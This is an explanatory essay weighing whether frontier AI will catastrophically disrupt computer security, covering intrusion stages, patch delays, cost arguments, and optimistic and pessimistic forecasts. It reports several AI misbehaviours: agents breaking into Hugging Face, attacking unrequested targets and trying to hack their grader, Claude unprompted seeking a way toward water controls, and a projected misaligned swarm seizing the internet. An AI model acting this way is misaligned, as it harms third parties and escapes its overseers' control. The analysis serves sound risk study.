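# Will frontier AI catastrophically disrupt computer security, and should we act on early warning signs before we know?

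## How attacks, flaws and fixes work, and what would count as a catastrophe

Computer security means preventing people from reading, changing or shutting down systems without permission. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can now do part of this work and part of an attacker's. They can find flaws in software, write code that exploits them, and write fixes. In late November 2026, an attack led Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take its online services down. The prime minister told a parliamentary committee that AI had enabled the attack, according to *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026). Some people expect such attacks to become so fast, cheap and numerous that essential services fail. Others expect a hard period for defenders, with more incidents and higher costs, but no collapse. A third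 view is that we don't have to settle this question yet, because governments, companies and AI developers can act on warning signs, which are observations that should raise the estimated probability of serious harm before it occurs. They can also turn some of these signs into triggers, which are observations named in advance that commit someone to a stated action.

### The stages of an intrusion

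An intrusion is a sequence of steps, and an attacker who fails at one of them usually gains little. The attacker first looks for a target, either by scanning the internet for machines that run software with a known weakness or by researching an organisation's staff and suppliers. The attacker then gets in through a software flaw, a stolen password or a deceived employee. The first machine reached is seldom the one the attacker wants, so the attacker moves from computer to computer, collecting passwords and wider permissions. The harm comes last, when the attacker copies data, stops a service, or locks files and demands payment (ransomware).

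Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, divide the same sequence into seven steps and grade how far the use of AI had progressed in each. Attackers were already using language models to scout targets. The team found only research demonstrations of AI being used to keep access to a machine after it restarts. They gave the highest grade to the final step, where the attacker does the damage, but caution that most incident reports disclose what an attack achieved but not how, so AI's part in the middle steps is hard to see.

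Each stage leaves traces. Scanning shows up in a server's logs. A break-in may produce a login from an unusual place or an unexplained program crash. While the attacker spreads, a clerk's account starts opening machines the clerk never uses, and the last stage often moves or alters data in bulk. After entry, these traces put part of the burden on the intruder, who has to stay unnoticed at every step, while the defender may need to notice only once. The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) gives the usual account of the attacker's advantage, which is right about entry: an attacker needs one exploitable flaw, while defenders must secure every asset, entry point and stage.

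Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defender has a 30 per cent chance of catching an intruder at each of the four stages, independently. The intruder gets through all four with probability 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, so even weak detection at each stage stops about three intrusions in four. If the attack runs so fast that staff catch it only 10 per cent of the time at each stage, the intruder's chance rises to 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, without any new technique. Real stages are not independent (a firm with nobody watching at night can miss the intruder at all four), so layers of defence help less than this arithmetic suggests. An attacker who can try a hundred firms for what one used to cost may also not mind failing at most of them.

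The National Academies see AI speeding up attack more than defense. Attackers can use it to scout targets, look for flaws and deceive staff in fewer steps and less time. Monitoring, checking whether an alert is real, coordinating a response and installing patches are harder to speed up, because several teams must agree and a careless change can break the system it was meant to protect.

An attack that achieves nothing else can still take a public service offline for a while, because defenders may switch it off when they detect an intruder. In ITPro's *DWP cyber attack*, Trevor Dearing of the security company Illumio says that defenders of large, old, interconnected networks often cannot be sure how far an attacker has moved, and disconnection is then the only safe option.

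### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they are not authorised to do. An exploit is a working method of using the vulnerability. A patch is a software change that removes the flaw, and it protects only the systems where it is installed.

In an invented example, a file-transfer program that hospitals use ships in 2023 with a flaw nobody knows about. On 1 March 2026 a researcher finds the flaw and reports it privately to the program's maker. The company's engineers reproduce the flaw, write and test a patch, and publish it on 30 April. One hospital installs the patch within two days. Another waits for a maintenance weekend in July, because the program supplies data to its laboratory and a bad update could stop work there. A small clinic never installs the patch, because the contractor who set up the machine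 has left and no one remembers the machine is there.

Until 1 March, anyone else who finds the flaw can use it while nobody is working on a fix. A vulnerability is called a zero-day if attackers are already using it when it is disclosed, or before a fix exists. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to respond. Between 1 March and 30 April, the maker knows about the flaw but the hospitals are still exposed, and their safety depends on the flaw staying secret. Sometimes flaws become public too early. In October 2026, a set of flaws called PHP2Shell became public before the planned patches, and the UK government reportedly took some of its own websites offline to keep attackers from using them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Welfare and Pension Services Taken Offline Following Cyber Incident*.

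Publishing the patch opens another interval, because anyone can compare the old version of the program with the new one and work out where the flaw lay. From 30 April, attackers can learn about a weakness that will remain at one hospital until July and at the clinic permanently. AI already helps with this kind of work. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes groups linked to nation-states that have used AI systems to analyse vulnerabilities after disclosure. Even an installed patch may not be enough. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), a study of AI agents at both attack and repair, points out that a repair which stops the original exploit may fail against a later attack.

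Recent British reports draw attention to old flaws more than undiscovered ones. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber security authority, has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* relays the agency's findings that the attempts stood out for their speed, persistence and low cost, while the weaknesses they used were not new. If that is right, a model can do damage without discovering anything, by trying old flaws on more machines than human attackers ever had time for.

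### Costs, agents and open-weight models

The offence-defence balance is how much attackers must spend to succeed, relative to what defenders must spend to stop them. If AI cuts both costs to a tenth, the balance does not change, even though attacks are cheaper and many more people can afford them.

Agents affect the attacker's side of that sum. An agent is an AI model that is given tools and a goal, and carries out many steps without a person directing each one. An intrusion used to require a skilled person's time, and such people are scarce. Agentic offensive frameworks, software that lets AI models run security-testing tools against a target, partly relieve that shortage. Developers build these frameworks for authorised testing, but attackers misuse them.

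Whether anyone can interrupt such an agent depends on who runs the model. A company that hosts its own model can detect a suspicious customer and close the account. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run, so its developer cannot monitor use, withdraw access or stop users from removing its safeguards. Defenders also benefit from open-weight models, since a hospital or a bank can run one on its own machines and keep sensitive data on site. But release is irreversible, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. If that is about right, restricting access to a closed model delays the spread of a dangerous ability by months but does not prevent it.

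These abilities are recent. In 2023 the models mostly helped programmers write code, which the programmers then checked and ran by hand. By 2025 Guo and colleagues reported that models had the skills of a security practitioner, but not an expert, on tests of exploitation. They also found that most AI-driven attacks on software had happened only in research settings. Agents took on more of the work that year. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one system working alone found 77 per cent of the flaws planted in real software by the organisers. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions.

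In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues, who describe both cases, still knew of no real-world attack that AI had carried out from start to finish. Agents lost track of where they were in long sequences of steps and could not recover from simple errors. In April, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing to look for flaws in important software. By July, OpenAI agents running with reduced safeguards during an evaluation had broken into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Developers and public institutes test for such abilities partly on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where they can try attacks safely.

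### More attacks, weaker defence, catastrophe

People in this debate often claim together that attacks will become more frequent, that defenders will do worse against attackers overall, and that a single event will be catastrophic. These claims need different evidence, and any one could be true while the others are false.

Frequency is harder to check than it looks. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, speaks of a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of incidents in the coming months. But Bengio and colleagues observe that a rise in recorded attacks could come from AI assistance or from better detection, and they leave open whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of attacks. More attempts also need not mean more successful intrusions. If attempts rise tenfold while the success rate falls from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the number of successful intrusions halves.

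Showing that defenders are losing ground would require comparing what each side spends and what it gets in return. The National Academies expect AI to favour attackers in the near term and think it may favour defenders in the longer run, with sustained investment. Guo and colleagues reached much the same view a year earlier. But the National Academies also acknowledge that there is no widely accepted framework for measuring AI-enabled cyber capabilities, so the near-term forecast rests mostly on reasoning about which side's tasks AI speeds up more. That reasoning is plausible, but it doesn't produce a number that anyone could track from year to year.

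A catastrophe is a worst case, and average outcomes are a poor guide to it. Security could improve in most places, and defenders could still suffer one ruinous event through a program that nearly everyone uses. Security could also worsen for a decade through thousands of moderate incidents without any of them being catastrophic. A forecast can sound like a prediction of disaster and still be fulfilled by a much smaller event. The NCSC considers it highly likely that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on the UK's critical national infrastructure by 2028, and Horne has said that AI will let attackers exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities "at a scale that was once unimaginable", according to *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026). An attack that locked one regional water company out of its own files for a weekend,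 without interrupting the water supply, would arguably fulfil the NCSC's forecast.

### Where to draw the line

The working threshold for catastrophic disruption is the loss of essential services to millions of people for days or longer, or economic damage of about $100 billion or more. The threshold includes lost services because money understates the harm of being without water, power or an income. It includes economic damage to cover cases where many firms suffer losses but no single service goes down. Both figures are conventions, and someone could defend figures half or twice as large.

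Without some line between strain and catastrophe, though, no event could count against anyone's forecast. A pessimist could call any bad outage the predicted disaster, and an optimist could call any outage that society survived mere strain. Discussing warnings also requires such a line. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of chance or a safeguard. A false alarm is a warning that led to expensive or disruptive action against a harm that would not have occurred. Both terms require a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, which people can only debate sensibly once they have said which harm they mean.

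Under this threshold, a year of unrelated ransomware attacks could cost more than 100 billion dollars in total without any one attack counting as a catastrophe. Such a year would be strong evidence that defenders were falling behind, and reason enough to act, but it would not confirm a forecast of a single catastrophic event.

The definition of a catastrophe also takes some care to apply. After a cyber attack, the Department for Work and Pensions shut down the online accounts for Universal Credit, a benefit that some 8.4 million people receive, and restored them only after several days. Despite the number of people and the length of the outage, the attack doesn't qualify, because claimants depend on the money far more than on the website. The department went on making around 2.5 million payments a day, according to LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack on Work and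 Pensions*. The attack would have qualified if the payments had stopped for the same number of days.

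## The case that frontier AI will sharply worsen security

Since old flaws tried on far more machines could already do great damage, the case for pessimism doesn't need AI models to invent new kinds of attack. In its strongest form the argument has five premises:

1. Skilled attack work becomes cheap, because AI models can do much of what scarce experts do.
2. This work runs at machine speed and against many targets at once.
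3. Within months of the first developer, many other people have models of the same ability.
4. Many organisations cannot repair their systems that fast.
5. Many organisations depend on the same software, so one flaw can harm all of them.

The first three premises support the claim that attacks will become more frequent. The argument needs the fourth premise to show that defenders will do worse, because defenders can buy the same cheap AI labour. If attackers take a day to turn a newly published flaw into an attack and a hospital takes three months to install the patch, giving both sides the same model leaves the hospital worse off.

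Someone could accept the first four premises and still expect only a long run of separate break-ins, each harming one victim. A catastrophe also requires the fifth premise, because that is how one success reaches millions of people in the same week. It also requires somebody who wants that result or doesn't care whether it happens. Ransomware gangs depend on victims who can pay, so more likely candidates are a state at war, a gang that loses control of its own program, or an AI system acting against its developer's wishes.

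### The price of expertise

Many experts expected Russia to launch a sweeping cyber offensive alongside its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but cyberattacks played a modest part in the war. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, attributes this partly to the labour involved. A sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of work, so it is hard to have one ready when an invasion begins. An AI system that could carry out every stage by itself would remove that limit. It would also leave governments less time to de-escalate a conflict.

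Withers has a good reason to expect models to keep improving at this work. A computer can often check immediately whether an exploit worked, without a human judge, so developers can train models on huge numbers of attempts.

People disagreed about how far the models had come by late 2025. In September, Withers described their ability to carry out complex attacks on their own as nascent, and noted that results in controlled tests were running ahead of practical use. A month later Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, wrote that agents rivalled and sometimes surpassed elite human hackers. Their evidence is strongest on finding flaws. In a few months, the AI company XBOW had submitted more than 1,000 new vulnerabilities to HackerOne, a platform that takes such reports from outside researchers. The seven teams in DARPA's competition had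 together found 54 new ones in four hours of computing. But finding a flaw is only one step of an intrusion, and XBOW and the DARPA teams had permission to look. For whole attacks, the essay cites a handful of cases, including an extortionist who had Claude break into networks, choose which data to steal and work out how much money to demand. "Nascent" looks out of date after Mythos Preview and the break-in at Hugging Face, but people still argue over Withers's doubt that test results carry over to practical use.

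Schneier and his co-authors make another point that holds whoever was right about 2025. An agent can beat people on speed, scale, scope or sophistication, and it needs only one of the four to be useful to an attacker. A model with the skill of a mediocre hacker is a new problem if it can work through ten thousand firms in a night. So the first premise doesn't require cheap expertise to match that of the best experts. The second premise has some field evidence too. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, reports that in September 2026 researchers at Google and Anthropic described several new cases of states and criminals using swarms of agents to automate their attacks, though these cases don't show how common the practice is.

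Withers argues that attackers would gain more than defenders from the same models, partly because the best ones are expensive to run. Suppose, with invented figures, that a thorough search of one system costs $1,000. A firm with 5,000 systems would have to spend $5 million to search them all, and spend it again when a better model came out. An attacker could spend $5,000 searching five of them and hope to find one flaw. Withers also thinks mistakes harm attackers less. A defender's AI may shut down the payroll system if it makes a mistake, while an attacker has usually lost only one attempt.

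The cost argument is hard to reconcile with the first premise, though, because it depends on the best models being expensive, while the first premise depends on skilled work being cheap. Both can be true if last year's abilities are cheap and this year's are not. Defenders would then face many ordinary attacks on everyone and a few excellent ones on whichever targets rich attackers choose. That would be bad, but it is a weaker claim than that everyone would face excellent attacks.

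### Months, not years

The heads of the cyber security agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand make this argument in Five Eyes' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a joint statement of 22 June. They anticipate that frontier models will exceed industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they write. They say AI will help defenders over time, but is also making threats faster, larger and more sophisticated. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* quotes their advice to assume that "breaches will occur" and to contain them before they become major operational and financial crises.

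This is a forecast about what models will be able to do, and it falls well short of predicting a catastrophe. It is better evidence of what five governments believe than of what will happen, and it's hard to know how much weight to give it. The agencies see intelligence that outsiders don't, but CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reports that they cite no classified sources or methods for their conclusion. Satter (2026), in *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns*, called the statement light on details. Most of its advice is decades old: patch quickly, take systems off the internet where possible, replace unsupported software, control who can log in, and rehearse for a breach. Organisations should do those things even if the forecast is wrong, so the agencies risked little by making it.

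The third premise, about the spread of capable models, has more evidence behind it. CyberScoop puts open-source models about six to eight months behind the leading companies. Sabin reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, has seen malicious users switch to open-source models after running into Claude's safeguards. CyberScoop also says that older Claude models and Chinese open-source ones could already do what had led the US government to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June. But this counts against the view that spread alone leads to disaster, because those abilities were already available and nothing that meets the working threshold for catastrophe has followed so far.

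Slow repair is the premise best supported by current evidence. The Five Eyes agencies single out operational systems with long update cycles and software that its maker no longer supports. Around the time of their statement, CISA, the US cyber defence agency, cut the deadline for federal officials to deal with serious vulnerabilities to three days, and Satter reports that it cited AI threats. The deadline shows how fast CISA thinks repair has to be, but it isn't evidence that anyone repairs systems that quickly. A hospital that waits for a maintenance weekend can take much longer than three days.

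Guo and colleagues found in 2025 that AI had done little to close this gap. Defenders were using it to detect threats, but not widely to prioritize or repair vulnerabilities. Better detection helps a firm remove an intruder, but it doesn't fix the flaw the intruder used, so another attacker can exploit it.

### One flaw, many victims

The fifth premise was true before frontier models existed. In 2017 the NotPetya malware hit Ukrainian businesses first, then spread around the world and did more than $10 billion of damage, according to Withers. That is about a tenth of the working threshold for a catastrophe. Pessimists extrapolate that AI will make such events larger or easier to cause. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have global impact. Researchers at Calif, a security firm, have used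 AI models to help build a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It could take over accounts on the messaging app WeChat and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking anything. Because specialists built it, the worm is evidence that AI can help skilled people make such a program, but not that an unskilled criminal could do the same.

Shared software also helps defenders. In the invented example above, the firm paid to search 5,000 systems by itself. If those systems all run the same program, its maker can search it once and send every customer the same patch. So one flaw leads to mass harm mainly when an attacker finds it before the maker does, or when customers don't install the patch in time.

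Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the boldest forecast of this kind. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, starts from the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader that was scoring them. The economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries about a swarm with greater abilities and a similar level of misalignment, meaning that it pursues aims its developers didn't intend. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like that could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" and perhaps do damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. (A botnet is a network of hijacked machines under one controller.)

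Amodei says a swarm could have this ability by roughly March to September 2027, but he gives no probability that one will use it. He is writing about AI systems that have escaped their developers' control, not about criminals using AI. His forecast therefore doesn't rely on the third premise, because the model could do its damage before anyone outside the company had a copy. It relies instead on a separate prediction, that misalignment will stay at a similar level while abilities grow.

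Several security specialists told Sabin that they didn't believe it. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said that the internet runs across many different networks and technologies, which makes a single takeover nearly impossible, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, said that an ordinary botnet runs almost free on the devices it hijacks, while a swarm of agents needs models and computing power. The provider of a commercial model can cut the swarm off, and an attacker who uses an open model instead has to pay for the computing.

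Lee's point is strong for attacks by criminals but weaker for the case Amodei has in mind, because OpenAI itself was running the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and a developer can cut off a swarm only once it notices what the swarm is doing. However, those agents were running with reduced safeguards, so the incident is a poor guide to how often agents in ordinary use would do the same.

Amodei has good grounds for saying that a similar accident with more capable agents would be worse. But he doesn't explain how a break-in at one company would lead to control of the internet, so that claim is hard to assess. A more modest claim would be easier to defend, namely that a swarm might cross the threshold without taking over the internet, by disabling a few large software providers for a week.

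### Why a temporary advantage could do lasting harm

Most of these writers don't expect attackers to stay ahead forever. Guo and colleagues think a coordinated effort could eventually give defenders the advantage, and Withers says the advantage is not predetermined. But the years before it settles could be dangerous whichever side ends up ahead.

A catastrophe has to happen only once, so even a temporary lead for attackers matters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the probability of a catastrophe is 0.5 per cent a month while attackers are ahead. The risk over two years is then about 11 per cent. If better defences then cut the monthly probability to 0.05 per cent, the risk over the next two years is only about 1 per cent, but people have already faced the earlier risk. If attackers were ahead for one year instead of two, the risk during their lead would fall from 11 per cent to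 about 6.

Some damage also remains after the flaw that allowed it is fixed. Nobody can make stolen medical records private again, and an intruder who got in before a patch may still be there after it. Withers cites the US intelligence community's assessment that Chinese state-sponsored hackers have been placing themselves inside American infrastructure networks, ready to disrupt them in a crisis. An attacker could gain such access during two years when defenders are behind and use it in the fifth year, when defenders are otherwise ahead.

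Defenders also have more to reorganise than attackers. Schneier, Adkins and Evron describe four overlapping phases for AI in defence, all of which they call speculation. First, researchers get better tools for finding flaws. Specialist teams then turn this into a routine service. Later, software makers build automatic discovery and repair into development, so that they patch flaws before release. In the last phase, organisations find and patch flaws in their running software without waiting for the maker. The later phases would require changes to procurement and a decision on who is liable when an organisation's own patch breaks a supplier's product, while attackers can adopt a new model without settling either issue.

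The bad period might also repeat itself. If a better model arrives every few months and a hospital takes that long to install the fixes for the flaws the last one found, the hospital never catches up, and the problem is no longer short term. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers and societies can change the chance of disaster from AI. One way is to give defenders a new model first, as Anthropic does through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. If open models really are six to eight months behind, that is roughly how long software makers have to find the flaws and their customers have to install the patches.

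## The case that security will be strained but not overwhelmed

Many people who expect security to hold up agree that AI is making attacks easier, but doubt that this will lead to collapse. They give four reasons: ordinary defences still stop AI-assisted attacks, defenders can search their own code first, attackers lack more than skill, and people have been wrongly predicting a cyber catastrophe for more than thirty years. Few rely on all four, and some who make one of these arguments are quite worried.

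### Known attacks and known defences

In January 2026 an unidentified attacker, with help from Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, got into the office network of a water utility that serves the Monterrey region of Mexico. According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, the security company Dragos found that Claude, unprompted, had picked out a system close to the water controls and looked for a way in. The attempt failed. The models had greatly sped up publicly known methods but invented no new way of attacking industrial equipment. Dragos recommended conventional defenses to other utilities, such as separating the control network from the office network and requiring strong authentication. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that experts similarly think people can largely control the risks of language models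 in general with familiar security and policy choices.

The Mexican case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attacker may have lost interest rather than been stopped by a defence. According to HeadTopics' *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも*, the login page Claude found required only a single password.

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general reason for calm. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world, rather than to a rival species. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says he expects AI's effects, good or bad, to take decades because there are many bottlenecks between what AI can do and those effects. But bottlenecks slow defenders more than attackers, because defenders have more to reorganise.

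In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Narayanan and Kapoor published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* in AI as Normal Technology. They agree with security practitioners that OpenAI had protected itself poorly, and say that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the incident. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with more capable agents, provided that companies and governments pay for research, turn it into usable tools and change how AI companies run themselves.

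Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, gives the best reply to this argument. He says that defence is possible and defenders can win, but that they won't, according to Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, a Romanian account of a *Financial Times* analysis. The Cipher Brief expects county water utilities, regional hospitals and emergency call centres to go unpatched for years. Even large companies have backlogs of hundreds of thousands of flaws and fix about 10 per cent a month, according to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security practitioners. At that rate, 28 per cent of a backlog would remain after a year even if nobody found new flaws. So many organisations go without the protection that known defences could give them.

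### Searching the code first

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a literature review, collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. Perhaps the simplest argument for defenders is that they know their own systems. Aikido, a security company, reports that across 1,000 penetration tests (authorised attacks) carried out by AI, those with full access to the source code found seven times as many critical problems as those with only partial knowledge of the system. A company's figure about its own field deserves some caution, but it is plausible that access to the code helps, and an attacker outside a bank usually can't read the bank's code.

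However, much of the software that the whole world shares is open source, so anyone can read its code. One example is PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites. Defenders' private knowledge therefore helps least with the software in which a single flaw could harm the most people, and they have to find those flaws before attackers do.

How much an early start helps defenders depends on how many flaws are left. *Cybersecurity after Mythos* argues that if each flaw is harder to find than the last, a few months with the best model give defenders a big advantage over attackers who get a similar model later. Its evidence is that advanced models found one old flaw in some of the most heavily tested software, and several hundred in the Firefox browser. The argument will be weaker if the next generation of models finds many more flaws in code that defenders have already cleaned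 up with AI, because defenders would then have to start again with every new model.

Defenders also need access to models that are good enough. Most had no access to Mythos Preview, which would leave them exposed if no other model could find the same flaws. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* tested whether cheaper models could. Its author, Stanislav Fort, is the chief scientist of AISLE, a company that finds and fixes flaws with AI, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. He took a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had showcased, gave eight models only the function that contained it, explained what the function did, and asked them to look for security problems. All eight found the flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). Only one of the eight fully worked out a subtler, 27-year-old flaw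 in OpenBSD, a related system, and another judged the code robust.

Fort had already done much of the search by pointing the models at the right function. In real use, a model has to search thousands of files, most of them sound, and avoid flagging the sound ones. A reader, Chase Brower, gave one of the models the *repaired* FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times on each version. All six flagged the broken code every time, but only one cleared the repaired code every time, and three wrongly flagged it every time. A model that flags both versions hasn't shown that it can tell them apart, so the eight-out-of-eight result is much less impressive than it first appears.

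A follow-up, *System Over Model*, is better evidence. Fort built a simple program that gives a cheap model whole files, has it look for flaws, and then makes it review its own findings sceptically. All six models he tested found the FreeBSD flaw at least once in three tries when given the 1,653-line file containing it, and five of them never reported it in the repaired version. Fort then ran OpenAI's smallest model over the core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review. His team checked the 30 or 40 most promising with the help of coding assistants, and FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed some of them as real bugs. The models cost less than $100 for the whole project. However, the method still needed experts at the end, and Fort had tuned it for the family of flaws that includes the FreeBSD one. He reports no result for the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

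If cheap models can find flaws, attackers can use those models too, which is why Resilient Cyber takes Fort's first test as bad news. The hopeful reading depends on flaws being harder to exploit than to find. When Fort asked the models how they would attack FreeBSD, they reasoned well, but none produced the inventive step that Mythos had used. Defenders can repair a flaw without that step, but this helps only while attackers don't know about the flaw. Resilient Cyber also describes a system, built on publicly available models, that exploited 174 of 178 publicly known flaws.

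Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, argues that AI progress is predictable, which would make it easier to plan ahead. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He told a US House subcommittee in June that recent gains follow a longstanding trend. Early in 2025, researchers forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from about 60 to 87 per cent within a year. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored about 80 per cent, and Mythos later scored 93. AI systems had also been finding real flaws since 2024, when one found a flaw in the SQLite database. Researchers at Berkeley used AI to find 15 more the following year. But a steady trend can still be too fast for the people who install patches, and Meserole himself calls the threat real.

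The best reply to the second argument is that repairing flaws has always been slower than finding them. In March 2026 HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty programme stopped accepting new reports because people couldn't repair the flaws fast enough, according to Resilient Cyber. Hurrying repairs is also risky. Adevărul reports that US officials linked rushed updates to recent outages at Microsoft and in American air traffic.

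### What attackers need besides skill

To make money from breaking into a company, a criminal still has to do other work, including picking a victim who can pay, negotiating, laundering the money and avoiding arrest. Marcus Hutchins, the British researcher who helped stop the WannaCry worm in 2017, says in Adevărul that most attackers won't pay to develop a zero-day if they can get in free by tricking someone into giving up a password.

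Suppose a gang spends 100 hours on each victim, 30 of them on breaking in and 70 on everything else. If AI cut the break-in time to zero, the gang could attack about 43 per cent more victims in the same total time. It couldn't exceed that, however good the model became at hacking, because the other 70 hours would remain.

*Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, by Joshua Saxe, a former AI security lead at Meta, supports this view with predictions about earlier AI systems. People expected convincing chatbots to cause a huge increase in social engineering (deceiving people into giving access), and expected the same of cheap voice systems for phone fraud and deepfakes for misinformation. Some of this happened, but far less than the more excited predictions suggested. The comparison is imperfect because writing a deceptive email never took much skill, whereas breaking into a well-run network does,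 so making that skill widely available could change more. Saxe also takes the danger seriously. *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, ChinaTalk's interview with him, covers both why AI has so far favoured defenders and how states will turn open-weight models into "billion-dollar cyber weapons".

AI can also take over some of the gang's remaining 70 hours, such as working out the ransom, which Claude did for one extortionist. If AI halved those 70 hours as well, the gang could attack nearly three times as many victims as before, and could profit from attacking poorer ones. Meserole warns that small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government may not have been worth a skilled attacker's effort, and that this will probably change as more of the work is automated.

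The number of gangs isn't fixed either. Charl van der Walt of Orange Cyberdefense, whose figures appear in Adevărul, says his team tracked about 1,500 cases of cyber extortion in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025, while the number of active groups rose from 33 to 114. Cases per group rose only from about 45 to 62, so most of the growth came from new groups. Better tracking may explain part of the rise, but the difficulty of running an extortion business hasn't kept newcomers out. As expertise becomes easier to get, more groups should be able to start.

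States are held back instead by the fear of retaliation, which can disappear in a war. Hutchins adds that outsiders see only the tools that major powers use, while much of those powers' work goes into building tools for later. None of these limits would apply to an accident. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's NCSC, told the *Financial Times* that his reasonable worst case is an attack that gets out of control with AI's help, a faster version of WannaCry or NotPetya. The third argument therefore gives good reason to expect less crime than the models' skill alone would suggest, but it doesn't rule out a catastrophe.

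### Thirty-five years of warnings

In 1991 the security writer Winn Schwartau warned the US Congress of an electronic Pearl Harbor. In 2012 Leon Panetta, the US defence secretary, warned of a cyber Pearl Harbor, but neither attack happened.

In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2013), the political scientist Thomas Rid argued that an act of war has to be violent, a means to an end, and political, and that no cyberattack on record had met all three conditions. He classified what people called cyber war as sabotage, espionage or subversion. This doesn't settle whether a catastrophe will happen, because a runaway worm that cost $100 billion could be an accident or a crime rather than an act of war.

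Sean Lawson, a communication scholar who has written at length about "cyber-doom" rhetoric, compared such scenarios with real blackouts, natural disasters and bombing campaigns, in which societies had usually coped better than planners expected and people had seldom panicked. Lee made a similar point about electricity in Scientific American's 2017 article *Is the Power Grid Getting More Vulnerable to Cyber Attacks?*. Operators could run the grid by hand, so he expected a realistic attack to cut power for hours or perhaps a day, and a week at most. In Transformer's 2025 article *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI wrote that NotPetya may have been the costliest cyberattack in history, and that very large attacks more often cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

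A long run of failed warnings is compatible with a risk worth worrying about, even if nothing has changed. If the chance of a catastrophe had been the same in each of the 35 years since 1991, 35 quiet years would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a chance above about 8 per cent a year. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate for someone who starts with no view about the chance, gives 1 in 37, or 2.7 per cent a year, which comes to about 24 per cent over ten years. This estimate should not be used as a forecast, because evidence about ordinary attacks may justify a much lower figure.

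The record of mistaken warnings counts against a new prediction to the extent that whatever prevented the earlier disasters is still in place. Criminals still need victims who can pay, and states still have to fear retaliation in peacetime. But the shortage of skilled labour, which helped to limit Russia's cyber offensive in 2022, is shrinking as models improve.

Infrastructure is also becoming less varied, for reasons that have little to do with AI. According to HeadTopics, Lee said in November 2026 that until about 2021 a substation in Washington and one in Tokyo used different equipment and communication methods, so attackers had to build each physically destructive attack from scratch. In 2017 he was already warning that common platforms were spreading and that operators were losing the ability to run systems by hand. The quiet years are therefore still good evidence about gangs that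 want money and states that want to avoid war, but weaker evidence about states already at war or accidents that spread through shared systems.

In Transformer, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz says that nobody has used language models like this before, so there is no database to consult and people may feel safer than they are. Her point is a good reason to be less confident in the record, but we can't use it to estimate how likely a disaster is. Expert opinion has also changed. In the same article, the security technologist Bruce Schneier said he was "not worried", while Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) predicted major implications for the security of everyday devices and services.

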